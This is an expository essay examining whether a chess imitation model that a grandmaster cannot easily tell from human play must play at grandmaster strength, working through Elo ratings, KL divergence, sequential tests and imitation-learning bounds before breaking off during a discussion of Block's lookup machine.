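# Does being hard to tell from a chess grandmaster imply playing like one?

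## The chess example and the claim it makes

The argument from indistinguishability in chess is an inference about how well a program plays, based on how closely its moves resemble a grandmaster's. It concerns imitation models, which are trained to predict the moves that human players made rather than to win. Unless the resemblance is perfect, a judge who sees enough of such a model's moves will eventually tell it from a human player. According to the argument, if this takes longer than a game of chess, the model should play about as well as the people it copies.

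Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) make this argument in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, a report for Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence. Autoregressive models, of which language models are the best known, produce output piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. In a one-paragraph example, the report describes a chess model with a "k-performance" of 250 relative to a grandmaster, which means that a grandmaster needs to see 250 of its moves, on average, to tell its play reliably from that of "a generic human grandmaster". The vast majority of chess games finish before 250 moves, so the model would be very hard to tell from a grandmaster in any given game. Barnett and Besiroglu conclude that we should expect its competence to be "similar to or possibly greater than grandmaster play".

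Set out in steps, the inference runs as follows:

1. A grandmaster acting as judge needs 250 moves, on average, to tell the model's play reliably from a generic grandmaster's.
2. The vast majority of chess games end before 250 moves.
3. In almost any single game, therefore, the judge runs out of moves before reaching a reliable verdict.
4. A model that a judge cannot tell from an expert is at least as competent as the expert.
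5. The model is therefore about as competent at chess as a grandmaster, or possibly more so.

Barnett and Besiroglu begin with the case where no observer could ever find a difference, which is where the general premise, that indistinguishability implies competence, is most plausible. The chess example is weaker because its judge only fails to find a difference within one game. The conclusion follows only if the premise also holds in this weaker case.

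An average of 250 moves can also hide a lot of variation. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, pointed out that a model's output might be nearly indistinguishable from a human's most of the time but occasionally contain clear tells, such as unnatural moves in chess. Such a model would pass for a grandmaster through several games and then make a single move that identifies it as a model, and if that move is a blunder, it may also lose the game.

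### Three conclusions in one phrase

"Similar to or possibly greater than grandmaster play" can cover three claims. The weakest is that any one game by the model looks like a grandmaster's game. A stronger claim is that, over many games against the same opponents, the model would score about as many points as a grandmaster. The strongest is that it may score more.

The claim about appearance follows fairly directly from the 250-move figure and the usual length of games. It doesn't settle what the player's results would be, because a player can lose without making a move that looks out of place. A conclusion about results also requires the argument's general premise.

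The suggestion that the model may be stronger than a grandmaster has the least support. Indistinguishability is symmetrical, so if it makes the model at least as competent as grandmasters, it also makes them at least as competent as the model, and the two must be equal. A limited test can't rule out a stronger model, but it can't rule out a weaker one either. A defender might reply that competence is a capacity, which a player can hold back, and that strong players can imitate weak ones more easily than the reverse. That is a fair point, but playing strength means the score a player can be expected to achieve, and a model that copies weaker moves gets the results those moves produce.

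### Playing strength and the grandmaster title

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which take their name from Arpad Elo, the Hungarian-American physics professor who devised the system. A win counts 1 point, a draw one half and a loss 0, and a player's expected score is the average number of points per game. The difference between two ratings predicts that score. If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, then A's expected score against B is

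E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table with very similar values to the formula's. In the table, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.64, 200 points to 0.76, and 400 points to 0.92, compared with 0.91 from the formula. An expected score of 0.75 might mean three wins and a loss in four games, or two wins and two draws, and the rating does not distinguish between them.

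After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between their actual and expected scores, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is normally 10 for players who have reached 2400, so a win against an equal opponent adds five points. A rating therefore summarises only results, while the judge in the chess example examines moves, so the argument has to connect the two.

"Grandmaster" is an inexact measure of playing strength. FIDE awards the title for life. Players usually earn it by reaching a rating of at least 2500 at some point and achieving "norms" in events covering at least 27 games. A norm is a tournament result with a performance rating of at least 2600 against opponents who average at least 2380. Winners of certain championships can receive the title directly if they have ever reached 2300. Ahmad Al-Khatib, whose peak rating is 2382, became Jordan's first grandmaster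 this way in 2023 after winning the Arab championship.

Grandmasters keep the title even if their play declines, so their ratings cover a wide range. Magnus Carlsen leads chessstats.app's *Top Standard Chess Players* with 2841, while chessstats.app's *Top 65+ Standard Chess Players in United States* includes a grandmaster, Raset Ziatdinov, at 2074. In FIDE's table, the stronger player's expected score rounds to 1.00 for a gap of 767 points. Even against a grandmaster rated exactly 2500, Carlsen's expected score would be 0.88. *Grandmasters and Masters*, a statistical chapter on the ratings of December 2020, also shows considerable overlap between the ratings of players with different titles, with a few low outliers.

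Most grandmasters rated above 2500 are near the bottom of that range. The July 2015 rating list had 542 active players rated 2500 to 2599, 187 rated 2600 to 2699, and 44 rated 2700 or higher. A "generic" grandmaster is therefore probably rated in or near the 2500s, and a model could match that player but still lose heavily to the best grandmasters.

### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and k-performance

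An imitation model assigns a probability to each move a human might play in a given position. In training it incurs a penalty for each human move it has to predict, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that move, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot and a confident right one almost nothing. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. If p stands for the probabilities with which the humans really choose their moves and q for the model's, the loss splits into two parts:

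H(p, q) = H(p) + D_KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of human play, the unpredictability that remains because grandmasters differ from one another and from themselves on another day. No model can remove it. D_KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the extra loss that comes from the model's imperfect knowledge of human habits. Its definition is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

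with the sum running over all the possible moves x. It also equals the average evidence that one human move gives an ideal judge, someone who knows both sets of probabilities exactly and uses them perfectly, about whether the move came from the humans or from the model. The unit of this evidence is the nat; one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose that in some position grandmasters choose one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, while the model chooses each half the time. The KL divergence is then 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020 nats. This calculation uses only the probabilities of the moves, not how much better one move is than the other.

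The ideal judge connects the evidence in each move to k-performance. The judge starts from even odds, multiplies them after each move by the ratio of the two probabilities for that move, and stops at a chosen level of confidence. Barnett and Besiroglu use 99% as an example, which means odds of 99 to 1, or about 4.6 nats of evidence. At 0.020 nats per move, this takes roughly 230 moves. An ideal judge who needs 250 moves gains about 0.018 nats from each, so the imagined model departs from grandmaster play at every move by about as much as a 60–40 split departs from an even one.

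On the same figures, one 40-move game would yield about 0.7 nats on average and turn even odds into roughly two to one. Barnett and Besiroglu describe the model as "highly difficult to distinguish" in a single game. That description is therefore compatible with a judge who already leans the right way but is far from certain.

The report deliberately defines k-performance informally, as the average number of samples a given judge needs to reliably tell the model from a human expert at the same task. The judge may have tools or unlimited time. A human judge will usually need more samples than an ideal one, and the report allows for this with a multiplier called the slowdown factor.

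*Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' May 2024 explanation of Epoch's method, uses a simpler example. A judge looks into two bags of marbles, one made by a human and one by an AI, then gets one of the bags back without its label and draws marbles until 90% sure who made it. The number of marbles this takes is the k-performance. Chess is more complicated because each move depends on the position that earlier moves have produced.

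### How many games 250 moves amount to

Barnett and Besiroglu cite the statistics page of Chessgames, an online database, for the claim that the vast majority of games end before 250 moves, but they give no average. FIDE assumes a 60-move game in its rules on playing time. This figure is for setting clocks and isn't a measured average, but it gives a rough sense of scale. At 60 moves a game, 250 moves make up a little over four games. If we take 40 moves as a working figure for an ordinary game, they make up about six.

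So in the published example, the model has to keep a grandmaster in doubt for about six games' worth of play on average, not just one game. A model that could do so for only one 40-move game would have a k-performance of 40, and an ideal judge would gain about six times as much evidence from each of its moves.

However, the stated reasoning doesn't depend on this surplus. It requires only that the game end before the judge is sure, and a k-performance of 60 would meet that requirement in most 40-move games. So if 250 is enough because it exceeds the length of a game, 60 should be enough too. If 60 seems too few, the threshold of 250 needs a justification other than the length of a game.

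In Convergence Analysis' retelling, the human player and the judge are both grandmasters, and most games finish in under 100 moves. The threshold is still 250 moves, which is now at least two and a half games. The retelling draws a firmer conclusion than the original, stating that the AI is "as good at chess as a grandmaster" and leaving out the expectation that it might be better.

The retelling also includes a calculation in which an ideal judge would need 25 moves to identify the model, well within a single game, and a human judge, ten times slower, would need 250. The same model can therefore be easy or hard to tell from a grandmaster depending on the judge, even though its playing strength doesn't change.

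### Why indistinguishability should imply competence

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the general premise as a fundamental assumption of their approach and trace the intuition behind it to Alan Turing's imitation game, the 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether an interrogator can tell it from a person. They also give the example of a language model that can write long, new code bases resembling those on the code-sharing site GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether the code compiles into working software. Such a model, they argue, has learned to program, at least in a functional sense. The example is persuasive largely because "every relevant respect" already includes whether the software works. An equivalent comparison in chess would include the results of games as well as how the moves look.

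Barnett has also defended the premise by arguing that if the model were worse than the experts in some way, a judge could look for the shortfall in its output and use it to tell the two apart. Barnett concludes that if there is no reliable way to tell them apart, there can be no such shortfall.

This argument is sound if the judge is ideal and has unlimited output to examine, provided that the shortfall affects the output at all. The chess example instead has a human judge and an average of 250 moves, so the argument rules out only defects large or frequent enough for that judge to notice in that many moves. A model might play like a grandmaster except for slightly clumsy endgames, and so score half a point less in every ten games against equal opposition. By FIDE's table, it would be about 36 rating points weaker than the players it copies. Yet six games, or about 250 moves, might contain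 only a few endgames and perhaps no mistake that a grandmaster would find odd.

Barnett and Besiroglu do not claim the converse, that a competent system must be indistinguishable from a human. They note that a program can be very strong at the board game Go and still play in a way that nobody would mistake for a human's. Sempere similarly argued that producing work nobody can tell from an expert programmer's is sufficient, but not necessary, to show that a system can program.

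The one-way claim suited its purpose of putting an upper bound on the computation needed to train capable AI. If a model that passes for a grandmaster must also play like one, then the computation needed to train that model is enough to produce grandmaster-level play, even if another method would need less.

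## What the mathematics guarantees about playing strength

The argument is strongest for the ideal judge, because human judges are much worse at telling the players apart. If even the ideal judge needs 250 moves to distinguish the model from a grandmaster, there is a limit to how much the model's games, and therefore its results, can differ from the grandmaster's. For results, that limit is loose, at about 300 Elo points.

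### The sequential probability ratio test

The ideal judge follows a procedure that the mathematician Abraham Wald described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the judge decides whether to stop or look at another, rather than fixing the number of observations in advance. As before, p(x) is the probability that a grandmaster plays move x, and q(x) is the probability that the model does.

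1. The judge starts from even odds, with a running total of evidence equal to 0.
2. After each move, the judge adds ln(q(x)/p(x)) to the total. Moves that the model is more likely to play push the total up, and moves that a grandmaster is more likely to play push it down.
3. If the total reaches +ln 9, the judge names the model. If it reaches −ln 9, the judge names the grandmaster. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to 90% confidence, and ln 9 is about 2.197.
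4. If the total lies between these limits, the judge looks at another move.

In the earlier example, where grandmasters split 60–40 between two moves and the model splits evenly, the move grandmasters prefer changes the total by ln(0.5/0.6), or −0.18, and the other move changes it by ln(0.5/0.4), or +0.22. Neither change is nearly large enough to show whether the model or a grandmaster is playing.

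To find the average number of moves, suppose that the model is playing. A judge who stops at 90% confidence is right nine times in ten, so the total finishes at +2.197 in 90% of tests and at −2.197 in the other 10%. Its average final value is

0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758 nats

A theorem known as Wald's identity says that this average equals the average number of moves multiplied by the average evidence per move. The average evidence per move, when the model is playing, is the KL divergence D_KL(q ‖ p). Dividing gives

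k ≈ 1.76 / D_KL(q ‖ p)

For k = 250, the divergence is 1.758/250, or about 0.0070 nats per move. Over a 40-move game this adds up to 0.28 nats.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Barnett and Besiroglu derive an expression for the same quantity in an appendix, but the derivation contains slips. For example, it uses ln γ in one place as the stopping level for confidence γ, where the test requires ln(γ/(1 − γ)). *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) uses a simpler rule, ln 10 divided by the divergence, which gives an answer about 30% higher. The rule leaves out the tests in which the judge reaches the wrong limit.

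Liu compares the running total to a random walk with drift, which rises and falls for some time before it crosses a limit. The number of moves this takes therefore varies widely around the average. If each move provides only a little evidence, the standard deviation is about three quarters of the average, or roughly 190 moves when k is 250.

The confidence level also matters. At the 99% level used earlier, k = 250 allows about 0.72 nats per game, more than two and a half times as much as at the 90% level. In the chess example, the judge can "reliably" tell the two apart, but no confidence level is given. Barnett and Besiroglu use the 90% level when they relate k-performance to computation. That level is more favorable to their argument because it puts the model closer to the grandmaster.

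### From evidence to expected score

A chess game's record shows the result, provided that it includes resignations and agreed draws. If the model scored much worse than a grandmaster against the same opponent, a judge who sees the records could therefore use the results to tell them apart.

Suppose that a grandmaster wins half the games against some opponent and loses the other half, while the model wins only one in eight. A judge could look at one game and guess "grandmaster" after a win and "model" after a loss. With even odds on who is playing, this guess is right with probability

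0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.6875

So if an ideal judge cannot do better than 69% after one game, the model's score cannot be lower than 0.125.

The general version of this reasoning uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that a judge can always tell apart. When the sources produce game records, an ideal judge who sees one game identifies its source correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2. The sources' averages for any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the score, differ by at most TV.

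Pinsker's inequality connects this distance to the KL divergence:

TV ≤ √(D_KL / 2)

Here D_KL is the divergence for a whole game. It equals the sum of the average divergences at the player's own moves. The opponent's moves contribute nothing, because the same opponent replies to a given position in the same way whoever is on the other side of the board. With 0.28 nats per game, the inequality gives

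TV ≤ √(0.28 / 2) ≈ 0.375

The ideal judge is therefore right at most 69% of the time after one game. (If the evidence is spread thinly over many moves, the figure is nearer 65%.) Against an opponent who holds a grandmaster to 0.5, the model could score as little as 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125. The Elo formula turns that into a rating difference:

400 × log₁₀(0.875 / 0.125) ≈ 338

Pinsker's inequality is slightly generous. An exact calculation looks for the score s at which wins and losses alone would supply the whole 0.28 nats per game:

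s · ln(s / 0.5) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s) / 0.5) = 0.28

The lower solution is s = 0.144, a shortfall of about 310 points. This calculation ignores draws, which reduce the maximum because they make a grandmaster's results less variable and a shortfall easier to see. If the grandmaster draws half the games, wins a quarter and loses a quarter, the largest possible shortfall is about 200 points.

A player 310 points below a grandmaster rated 2550 would be rated 2240, far below the 2500 that grandmasters usually have to reach. A k-performance of 250 moves does not by itself rule out a model this weak, though the calculation does not show that a model with that k-performance would be this weak.

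The games that grandmasters have lost illustrate how such a gap is possible. Each is a genuine grandmaster game, so a model that produced only such games would pass any test of whether a single game looks authentic, but it would lose every game. If grandmasters lose half their games against the same opponents, each loss doubles the odds that the player is the model. An ideal judge would reach 90% confidence during the fourth game, after more than 120 moves, and 99% during the seventh, after more than 240.

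This case is extreme and probably unachievable, since losing also depends on the opponent. But it shows why requiring a k-performance longer than a single game is too weak. A k-performance of 60 is longer than most games, yet by this calculation it would not rule out a model that never wins. Even 250 would not rule it out at 99% confidence, since 250 moves of such play would bring the odds to only about 76 to 1.

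### How long results take to show a difference

The same method shows how long an ideal judge would need if the moves gave nothing away and only the results differed. Take a model 200 points weaker than a grandmaster, playing opponents against whom the grandmaster scores 0.5. Its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)), or 0.240. The evidence per game is

0.240 · ln(0.240 / 0.5) + 0.760 · ln(0.760 / 0.5) ≈ 0.142 nats

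Dividing 1.758 by 0.142 gives 12.4, which rounds up to 13 games. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps, at 90% confidence, with 40 moves per game and no draws.

| Rating gap | Model's expected score | Evidence per game (nats) | Average games needed | Approximate moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 0.144 | 0.281 | 6.2 | 250 |
| 200 | 0.240 | 0.142 | 12.4 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.360 | 0.0398 | 44.2 | 1,800 |
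| 50 | 0.429 | 0.0102 | 171.5 | 6,900 |

Halving the rating gap roughly quadruples the number of games the judge needs, at least once the gap is small. Draws reduce that number, by about half if half the grandmaster's games are drawn. Even then, a gap of 50 points takes more than 80 games.

The last column also gives the k-performance needed to rule out each gap. If the only evidence is the number of moves an ideal judge needs, guaranteeing that a model is no more than 50 points weaker than a grandmaster would require a k of about 6,900, which is 27 times the figure in the chess example. Guaranteeing a gap of no more than 100 points would require a k of about 1,800.

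An ideal judge would probably detect a real model sooner, because a player who is 100 points weaker makes different moves as well as getting worse results, and the judge can use both. The figures are therefore the longest that an ideal judge could need, on average, to detect each gap. The model may be much closer to a grandmaster's strength than a given k-performance proves.

### Weakness hidden in occasional errors

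A more natural kind of hidden weakness is a model that plays like a grandmaster except that it blunders more often. Suppose that its play is identical to a grandmaster's apart from one type of error, which always loses the game. Let e be the chance that a grandmaster makes this error on any one move, and m the chance that the model does. The average evidence per move is then

m · ln(m / e) + (1 − m) · ln((1 − m) / (1 − e))

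A k-performance of 250 allows this to be 0.0070 nats, and solving for m gives the highest error rate the model can have.

Suppose grandmasters make the error on 0.01% of moves. The model can then make it on about 0.29% of moves. As a check, the first term is 0.0029 × ln 29 = 0.0098 and the second is −0.0028, which add up to 0.0070. The model's chance of making at least one such error in 40 moves is 1 − (1 − 0.0029)^40, or 11%, compared with 0.4% for the grandmaster.

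If grandmasters make a more common error on 0.5% of moves, the model can make it on about 1.5%. At those rates, 18% of the grandmasters' games and 46% of the model's would contain at least one such error.

We can convert these hypothetical rates into playing strength if we assume that the grandmaster scores 0.5 overall, that a player who makes the error always loses, and that the two players do equally well in games without the error.

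| | Error rare among grandmasters | Error more common among grandmasters |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster's error rate per move | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Model's highest error rate per move | 0.29% | 1.5% |
| Odds for the model after one error | 29 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Grandmaster's games with an error | 0.4% | 18% |
| Model's games with an error | 11% | 46% |
| Model's expected score | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Rating shortfall | about 37 | about 125 |

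The third row shows why errors that experts also make are the hardest to detect. An error that no grandmaster ever makes would identify the model immediately. If grandmasters almost never make a certain blunder, seeing it once takes the judge from even odds to more than 90% confidence. If they make it now and then, one occurrence only raises the odds to 3 to 1, and the judge has to wait for more errors.

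When the model's error rate m is close to the experts' rate e, each move provides roughly (m − e)²/(2e) of evidence for telling them apart. The excess m − e that can go undetected therefore grows with the square root of e. If grandmasters commit a certain inaccuracy on 5% of moves, the model could commit it on up to 7.8%. One such inaccuracy would seldom lose a game, but the effects of several accumulate.

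The figures for the rare error are, if anything, too low. The formula for k assumes the running total stops exactly at the limit, ln 9. A single rare blunder can carry the total well past that limit, and the extra evidence doesn't help the judge stop any sooner. If we account for this overshoot, a model with a k-performance of 250 could make the rare error on about 0.4% of moves, affecting about 15% of its games. The same correction loosens the bound on expected score for any model that can be identified only by rare, conspicuous moves.

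### Evidence from the model's moves and from its training loss

A model and a grandmaster have two KL divergences between them, and blunders can make the two differ. D_KL(q ‖ p) is the average evidence per move when the model is playing. It determines k-performance, which Barnett and Besiroglu define by the number of samples *from the model*. D_KL(p ‖ q) is the average evidence per move when the grandmaster is playing, and it is also the model's excess training loss. When the two players are close in every position, the two divergences are nearly equal. In the 60–40 position, both round to 0.020 nats. Liu states that treating them as equal is an approximation for a machine already close to the human.

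The approximation fails when a model makes rare blunders. Training penalises a model for giving too little probability to moves that humans played. Giving probability to moves that humans never play raises the loss only indirectly, by leaving less for the other moves. If a model plays a move that no grandmaster would consider on 0.7% of its turns and otherwise imitates grandmasters perfectly, its excess loss is −ln(1 − 0.007), or about 0.007 nats per move, the same as for a k-performance of 250. But the model would make at least one such move in a quarter of its 40-move games. An ideal judge watching it play would be certain it was not a grandmaster after the first such move, which would come after about 140 moves on average.

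For the blunder that grandmasters make once in 10,000 moves, an excess loss of 0.0070 nats means the model could blunder on up to about 0.75% of moves, compared with 0.29% when the judge's evidence comes from the model's own play. The share of games affected rises from 11% to 26%. Sempere's concern about a model that is human-like most of the time, with occasional clear tells, is therefore more serious if k is estimated from training loss than if a judge measures it by watching games.

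An estimate from training loss has another difficulty, because finding the excess requires first estimating the entropy of human play. As Liu explains for English text, the entropy of a natural source can't be calculated the way the entropy of coin flips can. In chess, an error of 0.007 nats per move in the estimated entropy would be as large as the entire excess that k = 250 allows.

### Why the bound supports "similar" and never "greater"

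Total variation distance is symmetric, so the bound allows the model's expected score to be up to 0.375 above the grandmaster's as well as up to 0.375 below. If the grandmaster's expected score against an opponent is 0.5, the model's could be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.875. That range runs from about 340 rating points weaker than the grandmaster to about 340 points stronger.

As k-performance rises, this range narrows from both ends towards the grandmaster's score. At k = 1,000 it is 0.3125 to 0.6875, and at k = 10,000 it is about 0.44 to 0.56. It never lies entirely above the grandmaster's score. More evidence of indistinguishability makes much stronger play less likely, as well as much weaker play. The 250 moves therefore don't support the "possibly greater" part of Barnett and Besiroglu's conclusion.

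The bound also treats departures from grandmaster play as equally plausible whether they help or hurt. In many chess positions, only a few of the legal moves are good, so a model's accidental departures are more likely to lose points than gain them. Anyone who claims that imitation produces a player better than the people it copies needs a separate reason to expect that player's departures to be improvements.

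### Independent moves and familiar opponents

The simplest form of the sequential test assumes that samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Chess moves satisfy neither condition, because a player's choice on move 20 depends on the first 19 moves, and an opening that both players have memorized offers different evidence from an endgame.

For the corresponding problem in language, Barnett and Besiroglu replace the independent probabilities with probabilities that depend on all the preceding text. They then treat language as a stationary ergodic process, which roughly means that its statistical properties stay constant and that one sufficiently long sample represents the whole. They acknowledge that natural language doesn't meet this condition and offer it as a useful approximation. The approximation fits chess less well, because every game has a beginning and an end, and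 the theorem behind it concerns very long sequences.

Treating each complete game as one sample avoids most of this trouble, because the moves within a game can then depend on one another in any way. The judge then needs about 6.25 games on average, each carrying 0.28 nats of information. The limit on expected score depends only on the information per game.

Successive games may not be independent, because one grandmaster's games share a repertoire and a style. A model that adopted a new style for every game could match grandmasters perfectly one game at a time, but a judge who expected a single player would notice the inconsistency over several games. The model's k-performance would then be low for a reason unrelated to strength.

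The assumption about opponents matters more. The divergence is an average over the positions that arise in the games the judge sees. If those games are against other grandmasters, the bound applies to results against similar opponents, but not against someone who steers the game into different kinds of positions.

Suppose the model loses every game in which a particular opening occurs, and that the opening occurs in one game out of 200. Suppose also that its play there is so strange that each such game gives the judge 10 nats of evidence, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. Averaged over all games, that is 10/200, or 0.05 nats per game, well within the 0.28 that a k-performance of 250 permits. The model's average score would fall by only about a quarter of a point per 100 games. But an opponent who knew about the weakness and could force the opening would win every time. Exploiting such a weakness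 is a normal part of competitive chess, since grandmasters prepare for particular opponents.

### Whether small errors compound

Even against familiar opponents, an imitation model reaches some unfamiliar positions through its own moves. In training, it predicts human moves in positions that humans reached. When it plays, one odd move can lead to a position unlike any in the training records, where its next move is more likely to be odd as well.

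*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that errors of this sort compound, and bounds the resulting loss by a quantity that grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem. Suppose a learner departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

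The reason, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), is that a learner who makes one mistake may never recover, so an early mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. With ε at 1% and T at 40, a learner whose mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes would average 0.4 of them, while the theorem allows a total cost of up to 16.

The worst case is realistic. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a system predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In testing, the system has to use its own previous prediction, so a mistake carries forward until another mistake happens to reverse it. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes gives 6.4 over 40 steps at an error rate of 1%, which is 16 times as many as if mistakes did not carry forward.

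A chess game is worth one point, so a player who has already ruined a position can't lose more than that by continuing to play badly. The expected loss from compounding errors is therefore at most the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any stage of the game, which is no more than Tε. This bound grows in proportion to the length of the game, T, rather than to its square.

However, ε is a poor measure for an expert whose choice of move varies, because it counts every disagreement, harmless or not. In a position where grandmasters split 60–40 between two moves, two grandmasters choosing independently would disagree 48% of the time, and so would a grandmaster and a perfect imitation. If many positions were like this, Tε would far exceed one point per game and the bound would be uninformative.

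Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring error differently. They analyse learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, the same penalty that imitation models in chess and language models use, and they compare whole sequences of behaviour instead of individual steps. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that

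expert's score − learner's score ≤ 4R · D_H²

R is the range of possible total rewards, which is 1 for a game of chess. D_H² is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here distributions over complete records. The formula does not include the number of steps.

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert choose differently at least once in a sequence. If the expert always responds the same way to the same situation, this probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting. The analysis can therefore switch between the situations the expert reaches and those the learner reaches without the extra factor that makes errors compound in the older theorem.

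Foster and colleagues remark that their bound would be trivial if it used total variation distance instead of squared Hellinger distance. That trivial version is essentially the bound that limits a model with k = 250 to a shortfall of 0.375. It already accounts for compounding errors, at least against the same opponents, because it compares complete games and assumes nothing about how well the model plays after its first departure. It also holds if the divergence comes from training loss on human games, since Pinsker's inequality works with KL divergence in either direction.

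What the more elaborate theorem adds is a faster improvement as the learner gets closer to the expert, and grandmasters mostly fall outside the case where this applies. For an expert who varies, the main term in the bound is

√(6σ² · D_H²)

The quantity σ² measures how much the expert's own variation affects the result. It would be zero if grandmasters only ever varied between equally good moves, but they sometimes choose a worse one, so the σ² term does not vanish. Where experts occasionally blunder, a learner can blunder somewhat more often without moving far from them, which is also why shared errors are hard to detect. Foster and colleagues also prove that no learning method can avoid the dependence on σ² in general, so for such experts, reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value may only halve the possible shortfall.

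The two theorems are compatible because the older one starts from an error rate per step and the newer one from a distance between complete records. The newer theorem also appears to conflict with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which proves that no algorithm can beat the quadratic growth without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues attribute the difference to how the learner represents its behaviour. Quadratic growth can be unavoidable if the learner needs a separate rule for each step. A neural network that uses the same parameters on every move has less to learn, so the same growth with the length of the task need not occur.

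The main results of Foster and colleagues also require that the learner be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. In chess, this is the most doubtful condition. A grandmaster examines possible continuations before moving, while an imitation model may choose its move in a single pass through a network. If no setting of the network's parameters reproduces grandmaster play, more training games will not close the gap. Foster and colleagues show that the gap can then depend on the length of the task again, if the best available model has a certain error rate per step. To rule this out, some available model must be close to the expert under a stricter measure that covers whole sequences. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) likewise describes compounding errors as a problem for learners that train only on recorded demonstrations.

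Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to copy other networks with the same architecture, which guarantees that an exact copy is possible. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow significantly with the length of the task in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow in a task that required closing sequences of brackets in the right order. They attribute the growth to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences. A human grandmaster is harder to test this way, because nobody knows what kind of network could copy one exactly.

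One remedy is DAgger, an algorithm proposed by Ross and colleagues that repeatedly runs the learner, collects the expert's choice in each situation that arose, and trains the learner on all the choices collected so far. If the expert can usually recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the performance gap between learner and expert grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. In chess, grandmasters would have to supply moves for positions from the model's own games, including bad positions they would rarely reach themselves. Recovery is also less certain than in a driving game, since a competent opponent will try to prevent it.

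## Whether a test of limited length can show ability

The mathematical bounds do not show why resemblance should count as a sign of ability, or whether a device could pass a test of any fixed length by a trick. Philosophers have argued over both questions since 1950, but mostly about thinking rather than chess. Only some of their objections apply to the claim about playing strength.

### Why resemblance counts as evidence

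In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing or hearing them, and has to decide which is which. Turing treated success as sufficient evidence of thinking but not as necessary, because a machine might think so differently from us that it would fail. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

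In one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator describes a chess endgame with three pieces and asks for a move, and the witness gives checkmate after 15 seconds. The interrogator chooses the position, which the judge in Barnett and Besiroglu's example does not get to do. In another question, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness takes about 30 seconds to answer 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the mistake, but he remarks that slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. To pass, a machine therefore has to copy human weaknesses too, which is another reason to read a pass as evidence of equal rather than greater ability.

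The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, whom Barnett and Besiroglu cite for their general premise, argues that behaviour should settle the matter because we can't observe other people's minds and have to infer them from what people do. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992), he imagines a pen pal of many years whose letters have convinced us that the writer has a mind. If the pen pal turned out to be a machine, he argues, it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion for this reason alone.

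However, Harnad sets conditions that the chess example doesn't meet. The machine must be indistinguishable "to any judge, and for a lifetime", and he dismisses talk of percentages in such tests as numerology. *The Annotation Game* (2008) describes chess as merely local indistinguishability and not really a Turing test, since a judge could expose the machine by asking it to do anything else. Harnad also separates two questions that Turing's game combines, whether the machine and the human can do the same things and whether anyone can tell them apart by how they do them. Barnett and Besiroglu use a limited answer to the second question to answer the first.

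In defence of limited tests, a claim about chess needs only a test of chess. But there is less reason to rely on resemblance in chess than in Turing's test, because we can observe the results of games but not minds. Shieber (2004) compares Turing's test to checking whether an object is a metre long by comparing it with one that is. This works if the two are indistinguishable in the relevant property, length. A judge who compares chess moves measures playing strength only indirectly.

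Other critics doubt the test for opposite reasons. *Peeking Behind the Screen* argues that only something with a human body and a human life could pass a rigorous Turing test, and that this makes it as useless as a test of strength that requires lifting a 25-tonne rock. This objection is about what failing shows, so it doesn't affect the claim that passing implies competence. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. This worry applies well to imitation models, since their training rewards resemblance. The bounds for an ideal judge hold however a model was trained, but a human judge checks only some features of play, and a model may match those without matching the rest.

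### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacks the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He describes a machine that has this capacity and no intelligence:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite.
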